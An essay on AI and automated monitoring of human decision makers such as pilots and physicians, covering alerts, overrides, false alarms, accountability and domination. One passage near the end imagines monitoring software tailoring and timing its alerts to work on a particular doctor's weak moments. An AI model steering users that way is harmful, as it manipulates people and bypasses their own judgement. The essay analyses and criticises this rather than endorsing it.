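# AI monitoring of a human user and the user's role as final decision maker

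## What it means for an AI to watch the person who decides

An AI system can monitor how well a person carries out a task, what they decide, and whether they are alert enough to continue. In many cases the person being monitored also has the final say, at least on paper. Pilots, doctors and drivers already work this way, and human-factors researchers have studied the arrangement since at least 1980. The monitor is the system that watches, the monitored user is the person who does the task, and the final decision maker is the person whose choice settles what happens after all the advice and warnings. Most of the difficulty arises because the monitored user is often also the final decision maker.

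For example, a physician at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai orders a mometasone nasal spray, an allergy treatment, for a six-year-old, and the hospital's software flags the dose. The physician can change the dose, or keep it and write down a reason. If a pharmacist is online, they receive the reason and have thirty seconds to object. If they don't, the prescription goes through. If they do, the physician can still reject the objection, give reasons again and issue the prescription.

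This procedure applies to what the hospital calls a warning. A milder level, the reminder, informs the physician without requiring a response, while at the mandatory level the prescription cannot go out unless the physician revises it. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the 123,914 prescriptions that the software flagged in 2024 in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*. Review stopped 0.99% of those with a reminder, 54.2% of those with a warning and 96.91% of those at the mandatory level. The comparison is observational, and the prescriptions at each level probably differed in other ways, but it is hard to attribute a spread from 1% to 97% to those differences alone.

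The software works from rules that people wrote. (Newer monitors, such as the AI Consult tool at clinics in Kenya, use a language model for a similar job.) Early in 2024, the rule-based software flagged between two and four mometasone doses a month. In April the pharmacists rewrote the dosage rule for children aged 3 to 11, and in May the software flagged 3,022. The physicians had presumably not changed their habits that quickly, but the pharmacists had changed the standard their prescriptions were checked against.

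### What a monitor watches, and what it does next

The Shanghai software watches decisions, while other monitors watch performance, meaning how well the person is carrying out the task. For example, the ground proximity warning system in airliners sounds an alert when height and rate of descent together suggest that the aircraft may hit the ground, or when the crew has not configured it for landing. The system compares its readings with set limits and does not require information about what the pilot intends.

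A system that monitors decisions needs a standard to check them against, such as a stated goal or a hospital's dosage rules. In *Intervention Strategies*, Earl Wiener, a researcher on cockpit automation, describes being aboard a Boeing 767 as its crew prepared to fly from Atlanta to Miami. The route passed a navigation point near Tampa called TEPEE. The captain typed TEEPE, which is near Waco, Texas, and the flight computer accepted it. The crew caught the error because the course line on their map display suddenly bent west. Had they missed it, Wiener thought, the computer would probably have warned them that they were short of fuel, not that they had entered the wrong point. The computer already held the flight's origin and destination but did not check new entries against them, and Wiener argued for building such a check.

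A person's bodily or mental state is harder to measure because no instrument measures fatigue or attention directly. The monitor must estimate them from signals such as gaze or heart rate, which is called state inference. These signals can be ambiguous, since a driver who looks away from the road may be drowsy or may be checking a mirror.

A monitor that finds something can respond in four ways. It can just record what it found, which leaves the current decision alone but lets someone else judge it later. The Shanghai software logged every flag, revision and written reason, so Tang and colleagues could count them. A monitor can also warn the person, who may accept or reject the alert. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) describes a 1978 landing accident in which the ground proximity system sounded three times during one approach. The captain carried on, crossed the start of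 the runway 61 knots too fast and ran off the far end. Under company procedures, the crew were supposed to act on the alerts, but nothing in the aircraft forced them to.

The mandatory level in Shanghai is a binding review, in which the result of the machine's check replaces the person's decision. American researchers tested something similar in a trial of a "nearly hard stop" against ordering the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. According to Penn Medicine, clinicians did not go ahead with the order after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The university's review board still ended the trial after six months because four patients had waited for a drug they needed, though none came to harm. The alert was effective because clinicians could not easily get past it, but this also caused the delays.

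The remaining response is takeover, in which the machine acts in the person's place without waiting for approval. Some propeller aircraft carry a device that senses a loss of engine power on takeoff and feathers the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air. Designers added it so that a crew in a hurry would not shut down the wrong engine. On a Swift Aire flight out of Los Angeles in 1979, a broken hydraulic hose triggered the device on a healthy engine. The crew then shut down the other engine, which was also healthy, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific with loss of life. The device monitored an engine rather than a pilot, but the accident shows a risk particular to takeover, which is that the machine acts on a faulty reading before anyone can question it.

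### Who watches whom

Wiener and Curry pointed out that monitoring can be automated as well as control. Most discussion of automation in 1980 assumed that machines would do the work and people would watch them, which is what happens when control is automated, as with an autopilot. Automating monitoring is a role reversal, because the computer then watches the human. On this reading, every stall warning and altitude chime in a cockpit is a piece of automation, even when the pilot flies by hand.

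Wiener and Curry treated the automation of control and the automation of monitoring as independent and drew them as the axes of a square. Control runs from manual on the left to automatic on the right, and monitoring runs from the pilot at the bottom to the computer at the top. An aircraft that a pilot flies by hand with warning systems on is at the upper left. An autopilot that the crew monitors is at the lower right, where Wiener and Curry also placed automatic landings that pilots only watch. They labeled the all-manual corner with high workload and fatigue, and the all-automatic corner with boredom, complacency and the erosion of competence.

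A camera that checks a driver's eyes belongs near the top of the square. If the driver is steering, it goes at the upper left. If the car is steering and the driver's job is to supervise, it goes at the upper right, because the driver monitors the car while a second system checks that the driver is paying attention.

Human monitoring of a machine and machine monitoring of humans can both fail in the same cockpit. In December 1972, an Eastern Airlines crew approaching Miami had a landing-gear light that would not come on. They left the autopilot to hold 2,000 feet while they took the bulb fitting apart. The crew did not notice when the autopilot disengaged. An altitude chime then sounded, as the voice recording shows, but nobody reacted, and the aircraft spiralled slowly into the Everglades.

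The square separates monitoring from deciding, which a single scale of automation combines. The best-known scale, ten levels by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, appears in the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997). It runs from a computer that offers no help, through one that acts if the human approves and one that allows a limited time for a veto, to one that ignores the human. The scale measures how much of the choosing and doing has passed to the machine, so an aircraft flown by hand would rank near the bottom even if it were full of alarms and a computer checked every move. But the square doesn't distinguish a stall warning, which senses the aircraft, from a camera pointed at a person's face, and it doesn't show what the monitor does after finding a problem.

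Wiener and Curry preferred monitoring meant to give people more freedom. They imagined an "electronic cocoon" around the aircraft. The crew could fly more or less as they saw fit inside it, and the system would alert them only if they broke through it.

### False alarms and misses

Any monitor sometimes warns when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) and sometimes fails to warn when something is (a miss). Wiener and Curry give the example of a false alarm on a DC-9 taking off from Denver in 1976. At about 150 knots, as the nose was about to lift, the control column began to shake, which signals an approaching stall. Airspeed and pitch looked normal, and both pilots had met spurious stall warnings before. They had a split second to choose between stopping, which would almost certainly wreck the aircraft but perhaps not kill anyone, and taking off in an aircraft that might not fly. They chose to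 stop, and the aircraft overran the runway, with severe damage and some injuries. It is hard to fault them, because although the warning was only advisory, they had almost no time to judge whether it was right.

*Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) gives two examples of misses, airliner accidents at Detroit and Dallas in which the system meant to warn of a wrongly configured aircraft failed or was out of action. The crews had apparently not done the check that their procedures required. Billings suspected that years of reliable warnings had led crews to treat a backup as their main safeguard, which would mean that the misses did harm partly because the system had been so reliable.

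Designers can trade misses against false alarms by changing the decision threshold, the strength of evidence at which the monitor alerts the user. A lower threshold produces fewer misses but more false alarms, which can in turn lead the user to miss real problems. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a 2026 study of hospital records, describes how repeated false alerts can get clinicians into the habit of dismissing alerts, including true ones.

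An alert can be correct by its rule and still be wrong for the patient. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts by the 62 primary-care clinicians who overrode them most often. Reviewers judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. Overruling a monitor is therefore not in itself a sign of carelessness, and the number of overrides is weak evidence of whether the person or the monitor was right.

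### The parts of the last word

The phrase "has the final say", applied to a doctor or pilot, combines at least four things: making the first decision, being able to overrule the machine, judging independently of it, and bearing responsibility for the result. One phrase covers all four because they usually occur together, but monitoring can leave a person with some of them and not others.

Whether the physician reaches a diagnosis before seeing the AI's depends on when the AI offers its suggestions. Trainee family doctors in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), typically described working out their own diagnosis before using a language model to cross-check it. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Interviews can't establish whether they manage this. The voice-based assistant in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence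 Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) instead made suggestions during the consultation, while physicians were still gathering information and forming hypotheses. Physicians sign the diagnosis in both cases, but only the trainees can be fairly sure that they reached their own before seeing the AI's.

Systems differ in how easily a user can overrule them. The National Research Council contrasts the Airbus A320, whose pilots can exceed its limits on extreme manoeuvres only by switching off certain flight computers, with the Boeing 777, whose "soft" limits a crew can override. Requiring a written reason, as in Shanghai, falls somewhere between letting users overrule the system freely and preventing them from doing so.

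Of an overseer's abilities, authority and responsibility, responsibility is the most likely to stay the same when the others change. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for describing human oversight, lists the three separately. In its air traffic control example, controllers know the traffic, may immediately ignore or override the AI's recommendations, and are responsible for intervening before an incident. But a collision-avoidance system in the cockpit can recommend a sudden climb or descent to the pilots, who sometimes follow it without telling the controller at the time. Some controllers saw this as an erosion of their authority, and the National Research Council agreed, but controllers remained responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

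Independent judgement is the hardest part of the user's role to observe, because users can lose it without anyone taking it away. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest case, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on advice rather than monitoring. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

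These radiologists could disagree whenever they liked. No rule bound them, no software blocked them, and the grade that counted was theirs. They had kept the power to overrule and, on many of those twelve images, lost the independent judgement that would have given them a reason to use it. The set-up was artificial, with a simulated system and an error rate of nearly a third, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a working clinic. That the two parts can separate doesn't depend on the size. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the same point about judges, physicians and caseworkers: a person may remain responsible for the decision while the system shifts their attention and confidence. (Its larger complaint is that debates about oversight dwell on this person at all, and too little on whoever has to live with the decision.)

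The Shanghai physician at the mandatory level is in the reverse position. They examined the child and made the initial decision, but the prescription will not go out, even if they remain convinced it is right.

There are three competing views on how to combine AI monitoring with a human's final say. One is that a person in command should be monitored because people fail in ways they do not notice. Billings drew this conclusion from the premise that the pilot must be in command. Another is that monitoring weakens the person's authority, since someone who expects a machine to check, correct and record every choice may stop making their own. The third is that the human should not always have the last word, because sometimes the person is too slow, too impaired or too often wrong for the machine to defer.

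## The case that a person in command should be monitored

The best-known argument that machines must monitor pilots comes from Billings, a researcher who also wanted pilots to keep their authority. He wrote his 1991 guidelines at NASA after 35 years of work with pilots, controllers and aircraft makers, and he worried that automation was leaving crews too remote from the aircraft they commanded. He told designers not to stop pilots from exceeding normal operating limits without "truly compelling reasons". He called some engine controllers "potentially insubordinate" because they cut power to idle when they detected an overspeed, whether or not the other engines were running.

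### Billings's principles

Billings started from responsibility. The pilot in command answers for the safety of the flight, and American regulations give that pilot nearly unlimited authority to match. His principles follow in this order:

1. The human operator must be in command.
2. To command effectively, the operator must be involved, either by flying the aircraft or by managing the people and machines that fly it.
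3. Involvement requires information. Without it, decisions approach randomness, though too much can be as dangerous as too little.
4. The operator must be able to monitor the automated systems, because they can fail.
5. Automated systems must therefore be predictable. A pilot who doesn't know how a system normally behaves can't recognise when it is behaving abnormally.
6. The automated systems must also be able to monitor the operator.
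7. Each element of the system must know what the others intend.

The argument that machines should monitor people, and not just be predictable, also assumes that people are fallible too. Billings thought human failures might be as unpredictable as those of computers. He pointed to navigation errors that crews had typed in, which had serious effects only much later. Like Wiener, he wanted the aircraft's computers to catch such errors.

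Later guidance still combined user command with monitoring. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, forbids automation that removes the user from command, because the user is responsible for the task and automation can fail. It also recommends adding monitoring to automation to limit the harm from human errors. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, extends the idea to AI that senses a user's physical, mental and emotional state, while people keep final decision-making authority. The more cautious opinion article *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* says designers should consider carefully when an AI should monitor a person, and notes that spelling and grammar checkers already do.

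### From responsibility to monitoring

The argument for monitoring a commander is roughly that it gives them more control over the outcome. Commanders are responsible for the outcome even when another person or a machine is flying the aircraft, and they make mistakes, some of which they don't notice. A commander who learns of a mistake in time can correct it or knowingly carry on, but an unnoticed mistake can take the aircraft somewhere nobody chose to go. A machine sometimes has the data to detect the mistake first. If it only issues an alert, the commander gains information and loses no options.

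Wiener cites a worldwide study that blamed crew error for about 70% of accidents in which a jet was destroyed, though the exact share is uncertain because investigators have to decide what counts as crew error. Crews can also have very little time to correct a mistake. *Human Factors Workshop* (Sumwalt, 2013), a set of slides by a member of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, includes a Colgan Air flight that lost 50 knots of airspeed in 21 seconds while approaching Buffalo in 2009. Fifty people died. An alert early in those 21 seconds would have been much more useful than the same alert at the end.

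The argument is most convincing for slips, where people act against their own intentions. The captain who typed TEEPE for TEPEE did not intend to fly to Texas, and an alert would have helped him do what he had already decided to do. The argument is weaker when the monitor disagrees with a deliberate decision. If a physician intentionally orders an unusual dose, an alert saying so helps only if it contains something the physician hasn't considered. The alert may also change how the physician judges the case, even though every option remains open. Whether the monitored person is still in control then depends on whether "control" means getting the intended result or reaching one's own judgement.

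The argument also supports only alerts, not takeover. Sumwalt's slides show an operator inside a "box" of safe operation. If the operator tries to leave it, the automation gives a warning or "automatically takes over" and brings the vehicle back. The slides list advantages of this arrangement but show only two question marks under disadvantages. For someone who cares about command, an obvious disadvantage of takeover is that it removes the option to continue. Billings wanted pilots near a safe limit to get a warning and time to correct the problem themselves. The FAA's rule is that users should be able to override automation, except when they have no time to decide. That exception is based on the limits of human speed, and the argument from command can't justify it.

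### Why the monitor needs to know the goal

A monitor that checks behaviour against a standard will sometimes flag an action that the person chose for a good reason. Billings cites a report of a wide-body airliner's crew avoiding a collision with an abrupt turn at 50 degrees of bank, a turn that is an error by the standards of normal airline flying.

The last minute of US Airways Flight 1549 is a fuller example. On 15 January 2009 the Airbus A320 hit a flock of birds after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York and lost almost all its thrust. Captain Chesley Sullenberger told the controller, "We're gonna be in the Hudson." According to the transcript published by ABC7 New York, the ground proximity system began repeating "Pull up" 27 seconds later. It then sounded "Too low. Terrain" and "Too low. Gear", the latter because the wheels were up. But the crew meant to land on the water, and they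 lacked the thrust to climb. All 155 people aboard got out, five of them with serious injuries according to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*.

The alerts were correct by the system's rules, which assumed that a crew near the ground wanted either to land on a runway or to climb. Airbus crews could correct that assumption by inhibiting the alerts, which in effect told the system that they intended to land on water. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the separate checklist for ditching included a step to inhibit the ground proximity and terrain alerts. The investigators found that the checklist for losing both engines was inconsistent with the ditching checklist. Inhibiting the alerts also takes time and a free hand, which are scarce in an aircraft without power.

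Inaction is even harder to interpret. Billings pointed out that a pilot's decision to do nothing looks the same from outside as a failure to act. He also thought shared intent mattered most in emergencies, when people depart from normal procedure and have less time to explain themselves. In one study he cites, the handling of an in-flight emergency led to another problem in about a third of cases. Billings thought better communication would probably have prevented some of these problems, though the data couldn't establish this.

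A monitor can be told a person's goal or infer it from what they do. Wiener preferred direct communication, because mistaken inferences might introduce more errors than they removed.

### Crews already monitor one another

Defenders can also point to human teams, where people check their leader's work without taking over the leader's job. *Is There a "Big Five" in Teamwork?* (Salas, Sims and Burke, 2005) reviewed about twenty years of research and proposed five core components of teamwork, including team leadership and mutual performance monitoring. Mutual performance monitoring means keeping track of colleagues' work while doing your own, to catch mistakes before or soon after they happen. The two components are compatible in this account, since part of the leader's job is to establish that team members should monitor one another.

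An incident report that Wiener reproduces shows a first officer catching a captain's error while the captain remained in charge. The crew had clearance to fly to Farmington, Missouri, and the first officer entered it correctly. About a minute and a half later, the captain entered Farmington again and remarked that it was 1,061 miles away. The first officer thought this was odd, checked, and found that the captain had selected Farmington, New Mexico.

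Rank can also prevent this kind of correction. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* gives the example of the 1977 Tenerife disaster, the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which investigators cited the junior crew's reluctance to challenge their KLM captain as a contributing factor. The crew's deference did not give the captain better control of the flight.

The research is less conclusive than the anecdotes. Salas and colleagues cite a study in which teams performed better after training in performance monitoring, adaptation and leadership, but the teams learned all three, so the study can't show how much monitoring contributed. Much of the rest of their account is propositions for other researchers to test. They also note that if nobody makes a mistake, researchers have no accepted way to tell whether anyone was monitoring.

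Salas and colleagues hold that effective monitoring requires team members to share an understanding of the task, or they will check one another against different plans. Team members also need to trust one another, or they will see monitoring as colleagues keeping tabs on them. The first condition is close to Billings's principle about intent. The second is harder to apply to a machine, because trusting a colleague includes believing that they will protect your interests, and an alarm does not consider them.

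### The ground proximity warning

The best historical evidence for this view comes from ground proximity warning systems, the kind of system that sounded over the Hudson. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514, which had no such system, descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. *Enhanced ground proximity warning systems come of age*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, describes the crash as the latest in a long string of accidents in which crews flew working aircraft into the ground.

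Congress required the system in airliners at about that time. By 1980 Wiener and Curry could report a dramatic fall in such accidents, both in the United States and worldwide. Billings cited some evidence that incidents of "controlled flight toward terrain" had replaced the accidents. This would mean that crews were still making the mistake but finding out in time to correct it. The system only sounded an alert, and the crews made the correction themselves.

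The decline continued with better equipment. Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety* reports that the accident rate fell by a factor of seven from 1998, and that almost 99% of flights now have some form of terrain warning. These comparisons over time can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of other improvements, including low-altitude alerts for controllers on the ground. Still, the decline was large and the warnings work in a simple way, so they probably caused much of it.

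Wiener and Curry write that pilots nevertheless often denounced the system for its frequent false alarms, which were annoying and could be dangerous. The two researchers still judged the system very favourably on balance. Wiener later noted that crews were also sometimes unsure which of its several modes had set off an alert.

Pilots learned from the false alarms to check an alert before acting on it, which was reasonable but sometimes fatal. According to AOPA, the early system typically sounded for less than ten seconds before a crash, and the average pilot took about 5.5 seconds to react. That left under five seconds to find out whether the alert was real. The freedom to reject an alert keeps the pilot in command, but in these accidents the pilot hardly had time to use it. The original system measured only the height above the ground directly below, so it gave little notice of a steep slope.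 Part of the remedy was an enhanced version in the 1990s, which used a database of terrain and obstacles to give earlier warnings.

Ground proximity is also unusually easy to monitor. Almost every crew wants to avoid hitting terrain, so designers could build that goal into the system and be right on nearly every flight. A doctor's goal in choosing a treatment is harder to specify in advance, so the success of the ground warning is weaker evidence for monitoring such decisions.

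### Is a monitor like a colleague?

The teamwork argument works only if a machine monitor resembles a colleague in the ways that matter. The Hudson landing shows one difference. As the alerts sounded, Sullenberger asked his first officer, Jeff Skiles, "Got any ideas?" Skiles replied, "Actually not," according to the Arizona Daily Star. Sullenberger at least learned that Skiles had no better option. He couldn't ask the warning system anything or explain to it why he was descending.

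Defenders can answer that a pilot can carry on despite an advisory alert without having to explain why, although an alarm that won't stop still takes up attention. Their better answer is that the ground proximity system's inability to accept an explanation is a limitation of that particular design. Billings's principle about intent already calls for communication in both directions, and a monitor that could accept an explanation would be more like a colleague than the ground proximity system is.

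A colleague in the cockpit also shares the danger, which gives them a reason to speak up and a reason not to distract the captain needlessly. But air traffic controllers monitor pilots without sharing their danger, and Billings counted this among the important checks in aviation. The junior crew at Tenerife shared all of the danger and still hesitated to speak up. A machine won't stay silent to protect a career or out of fear of the captain, but its false alarms burden the crew rather than the machine, so designers have to take that burden into account.

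Machine monitoring also raises a concern about records, because a machine can store everything and make it available to people who weren't there, while a colleague forgets most of what they see. Pilots already work with voice recorders, and investigators are careful about what they conclude from them. Reitan warns in *Specialist’s Factual Report of Investigation*, an NTSB report on a cockpit recording, that transcription is not a precise science and that extracts taken out of context "could be misleading". Even a complete record can give a poor account of why someone acted. Defenders of monitoring can reply that alerts don't require permanent records. The ground proximity warning, for example, prevents a crash by sounding in the cockpit. But that reply doesn't apply to monitors that also keep a log, as the one in Shanghai does.

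Some researchers object to the analogy itself. Xu reports a concern, associated with the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, that treating AI as a teammate may lead designers to build systems that people can't control. Xu keeps the idea of collaboration but insists that people lead. Billings had less need of the analogy because he regarded automation as a tool or resource. He thought other people were ultimately responsible for monitoring people. A machine monitor could interfere with this human monitoring, since the FAA warns that automation can reduce crew members' ability to check one another.

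### What the view needs to be true

Whether monitoring helps a commander depends on the person, the task and the system. The commander must make errors they would want to correct, and the monitor must detect enough of them in time to correct them. It also needs enough information about the commander's goal and condition to keep false alarms from obscuring useful alerts. The commander must have the time and freedom to reject bad alerts, and must act on good ones.

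For terrain warnings, the accident record supports the claim about detection, and the early false alarms show how the other claims can fail. The case for monitoring also depends on the alerts improving outcomes more than monitoring harms the person's judgement. Accident counts are a poor measure of that harm, because a crew can avoid a mountain and still have become less able to decide without the alarm.

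## The case that being watched weakens the decision maker

An 86-year-old patient has fallen twice this year, and her blood pressure is above the hospital's target. Her doctor decides against a second drug, because lower blood pressure could make her dizzy and lead to another fall. The hospital's monitoring software flags the decision. The doctor can keep to the plan, but the software will log the disagreement and someone may review it. Knowing this, the doctor orders the drug.

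Suppose the original plan was unusual but sound. The alert was only advisory, but the patient still gets a drug her doctor thought she was better off without. Psychology, political philosophy, law and the study of accidents each explain what went wrong differently, and each explanation would lead the hospital to make a different change.

### Choosing what is easiest to defend

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone. The argument is that people who expect to justify a decision lean towards what their audience will accept, which is sometimes not the best option. So a monitor can make decisions worse just by reporting them to someone, even if nobody ever blocks or reverses one.

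Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested the first premise in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. They asked 325 people for their opinions on four political issues, including capital punishment and university tuition. Some believed their answers were anonymous. The others expected to explain their opinions to another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, as conservative or not at all. Some people wrote down their thoughts before giving an opinion, and some did so afterwards. Among those who wrote down their thoughts first, people who expected no audience averaged 4.80 on a seven-point scale of liberalism, those expecting a liberal averaged 5.49, and those expecting a conservative averaged 4.37.

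The participants seem to have tried out the listener's point of view and partly persuaded themselves, so they were probably not just saying what the listener wanted to hear. People who gave their opinion before writing anything hardly moved towards the listener's view. Among those who wrote down their thoughts first, the shift shrank once the researchers took account of those thoughts. A doctor who did the same might sincerely come to prefer the drug without noticing that they had given way.

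These participants faced only a conversation with a stranger, but professionals can respond similarly. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting. Accountability could lead them to emphasize information their key constituencies would accept rather than the most accurate information. Clinicians in the focus groups of *Risks to the clinician of risk management* said they expected scrutiny if a patient they had made a decision about went on to "do something", and one said, "I don't fancy making that decision."

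McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model how this pressure can change a choice. In the doctor's case, let U be the harm of giving an unneeded drug and M the harm of withholding a needed one. A doctor who thinks only of the patient withholds the drug as long as the probability that she needs it is no higher than

U / (U + M).

Now suppose that the doctor also bears a personal cost, D, if they go against the alert and turn out to be wrong. The threshold falls to

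U / (U + M + D).

In an invented example, U is 2 and M is 3, so the threshold is 40%. The doctor considers the alert, puts the probability at 30%, and withholds the drug. If D is 3, the threshold drops to 25%, and the same doctor orders the drug on the same evidence, which raises the expected harm to the patient from 0.9 to 1.4. The doctor has learned nothing new about the patient and is only less willing to risk wrongly withholding the drug. Tetlock and Mellers make the same point about intelligence analysts in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. Pressure may lead analysts to miss fewer threats and raise more false alarms without making them any better at telling real threats from noise.

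The best reply is that accountability can also make people more careful, and the 1989 experiment itself supports this. Tetlock and colleagues scored, from 1 to 7, how far each person recognised and connected different sides of an issue. Among people who wrote before giving their opinions, those expecting a listener of unknown views scored 2.05, against 1.56 for those expecting no audience. Those expecting a listener had no position to copy, so they apparently tried to anticipate objections. The effect reversed among people who had already given their opinions. They scored 1.39 with a listener of unknown views and 1.64 with none, apparently because people who had to answer for a stated opinion put their effort into defending it.

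The wider research is just as mixed. Lerner and Tetlock surveyed it in 1999, and Tetlock and Mellers list both benefits, such as better-calibrated probability estimates, and harms, such as greater aversion to risk. Gill, Lerner and Meosky (2017), in *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education*, conclude that each of the four kinds of accountability they review, based on outcomes, rules, markets or professional standards, can help or hurt. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability nearly always influences decisions, though not always for the better. Sometimes it may neither help nor hurt. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found no significant benefit from holding people to account for either their reasoning or their results. More complex thinking is also not necessarily more accurate, so the reply shows that accountability can make people more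 careful, but not that monitors usually do.

A rule-based monitor is also the wrong kind of audience for the doctor's reply, because the doctor already knows what it will accept. Billings wanted automated systems to be predictable, but predictability also makes a monitor easy to conform to. A hospital could get closer to the helpful condition by asking for the doctor's reasons before showing the alert and having a colleague judge them. However, Tetlock and Mellers warn that reviews of people's reasoning can become a ritual in which people put their effort into looking rigorous.

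Two other remedies follow from the model. McLaughlin and Spiess show that an algorithm can improve decisions by withholding its recommendation when it is unsure, because the person then has no recommendation to deviate from. The hospital could also log agreements as well as disagreements. If reviewers examined agreements too, and criticised both kinds of mistake in proportion to the harm, U and M would both double in the example and the threshold would return to 40%. The argument from accountability therefore counts against monitors that report to someone with power over the user, especially those that report only dissent. It is much weaker against an alert that only the doctor sees.

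### A power that nobody has used

Suppose the hospital has never opened its log. On a common view of freedom, associated with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, the doctor is as free as before because nobody has interfered. Philip Pettit, who belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, disagrees. That tradition goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the US Republican Party.

*Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) compares a person's options to doors. Berlin's account of freedom requires every door to be open, and Pettit's also requires that no doorkeeper be able to close one at will. Ethics Matters' *Enjoying freedom of will and freedom of status* gives the example of Nora, whose husband is allowed to decide where she goes and whom she sees. He dotes on her and lets her do as she likes, but republicans still consider her unfree because she can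 do so only while he remains willing.

One argument against monitoring relies on what Pettit calls domination. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes an early definition, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in choices the other could make. The argument is that whoever controls the monitor can interfere in the user's decisions, and the user has no effective way to check that power. The controller would therefore dominate the user even if it rarely interferes.

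The monitor is unlikely to be the dominator, because Pettit reserves that role for agents, either individuals or corporate bodies, and the hospital's software is neither. Hamilton reports an argument by Sparks and Jayaram that algorithms might even reduce domination, since they have no will of their own and leave less to officials' discretion. But Sparks and Jayaram accept that an algorithm can transmit the will of its creators. In the doctor's case, the dominator is more likely to be the hospital, or the people there who write the rules and read the log. The pharmacists in Shanghai had a good deal of this power when they rewrote the children's dosage rule.

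On Pettit's account, the log can also change the doctor's options before anyone reads it. He holds that attaching a penalty to an option replaces it with a different one, so "withhold the drug" becomes "withhold the drug and risk an investigation". Goldwater, who defends the rival view, argues that supposed cases of unfreedom without interference do involve interference. If so, the doctor can object to the log without relying on republican theory. The views still seem to differ over a hospital whose managers could punish dissent but have never done so or threatened to. For Pettit, the doctors there depend on the managers' goodwill. Measuring the doctors' prescriptions would not settle whether that dependence is bad in itself, because that is a question of value.

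Rules that the user can enforce are the best reply. Pettit would keep the state's power but put it under the control of the people subject to it, through known laws, information and ways to challenge officials. He also wants the law to protect workers and let them unionise. A hospital could likewise open its log only for listed purposes, let doctors read and answer their entries, and allow appeals to someone whom the managers cannot dismiss. A policy that managers could revoke at will would not be enough, since Nora's husband could make the same kind of promise. Pettit's test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Enforceable rules might not remove every such reason, but they can greatly reduce domination, which comes in degrees.

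A doctor who asks for a monitor and can switch it off is in a better position still. On Pettit's 2024 account, even a welcome hindrance is a loss of freedom unless the person controls it. Hamilton recalls Pettit's remark that an alcoholic may thank you for locking the drinks cupboard, but on this account the alcoholic still loses freedom unless they control the lock.

The argument must also take the patient into account. A doctor's authority over treatment differs from freedom of speech or movement, which Pettit counts among the basic liberties, because the doctor holds it for someone else's benefit. A doctor whom nobody could check would have considerable power over a frail 86-year-old. Some monitoring of doctors may therefore be desirable by republican standards, and the objection is to monitoring at management's discretion.

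### Steering without forbidding

A monitor that watches the same doctor for months could learn that the doctor accepts suggestions more readily at the end of a shift, or gives in when an alert mentions review. Suppose this is why the alert about the 86-year-old opened with the log. The doctor still had the same options, but the software chose the wording because it works on this doctor.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) named this kind of influence in *‘Hypernudge’*. Thaler and Sunstein define an ordinary nudge as one that changes behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or changing economic incentives much. Yeung's example is a speed hump, which is the same for every vehicle, including an ambulance on a call. She compares it with Google Maps, which tracks each driver and, if the driver ignores a suggestion, works out a new one from the driver's new position. A hypernudge adjusts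 to the person's behaviour and to trends across the whole population, and sends data back to the designer, who can use them for other purposes.

Yeung's objection assumes that a person chooses autonomously when they can justify the choice by reasons they have identified and endorsed. Many nudges bypass those reasons by exploiting mental shortcuts. A system that steers someone this way therefore makes part of the choice for them, even though every option remains available. Pettit would agree for a different reason, since he considers manipulating how someone perceives an option a way of hindering their choice.

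The best reply, by the same standard, is that some alerts engage the doctor's judgement. For example, an alert might give the patient's blood pressure and the target, and point out that the doctor has ordered only one drug. The doctor can check all of this, and can answer that the target doesn't account for the risk of falls. An alert saying that most colleagues would add a drug may also be true, but it gives the doctor little to check about this patient and puts some pressure on the doctor to conform.

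Checkable reasons are not a complete defence, because a system with several true reasons to offer could pick the one that the doctor finds hardest to resist. One test is whether the alert would still work if the doctor knew why it had appeared in that form. Yeung imagines a cafeteria with a sign explaining that the manager has displayed the healthy food more prominently so that customers will choose it. The sign makes the nudge transparent but probably weakens it. Similarly, a doctor who learned that a message had been timed for the end of a long shift would probably find it less persuasive, whereas knowing why a blood pressure reading is on the screen would not make the reading less persuasive.

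General consent is a weaker safeguard. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters online would take 244 hours a year. She also argues that consent to data collection does not cover deception, which would need specific consent.

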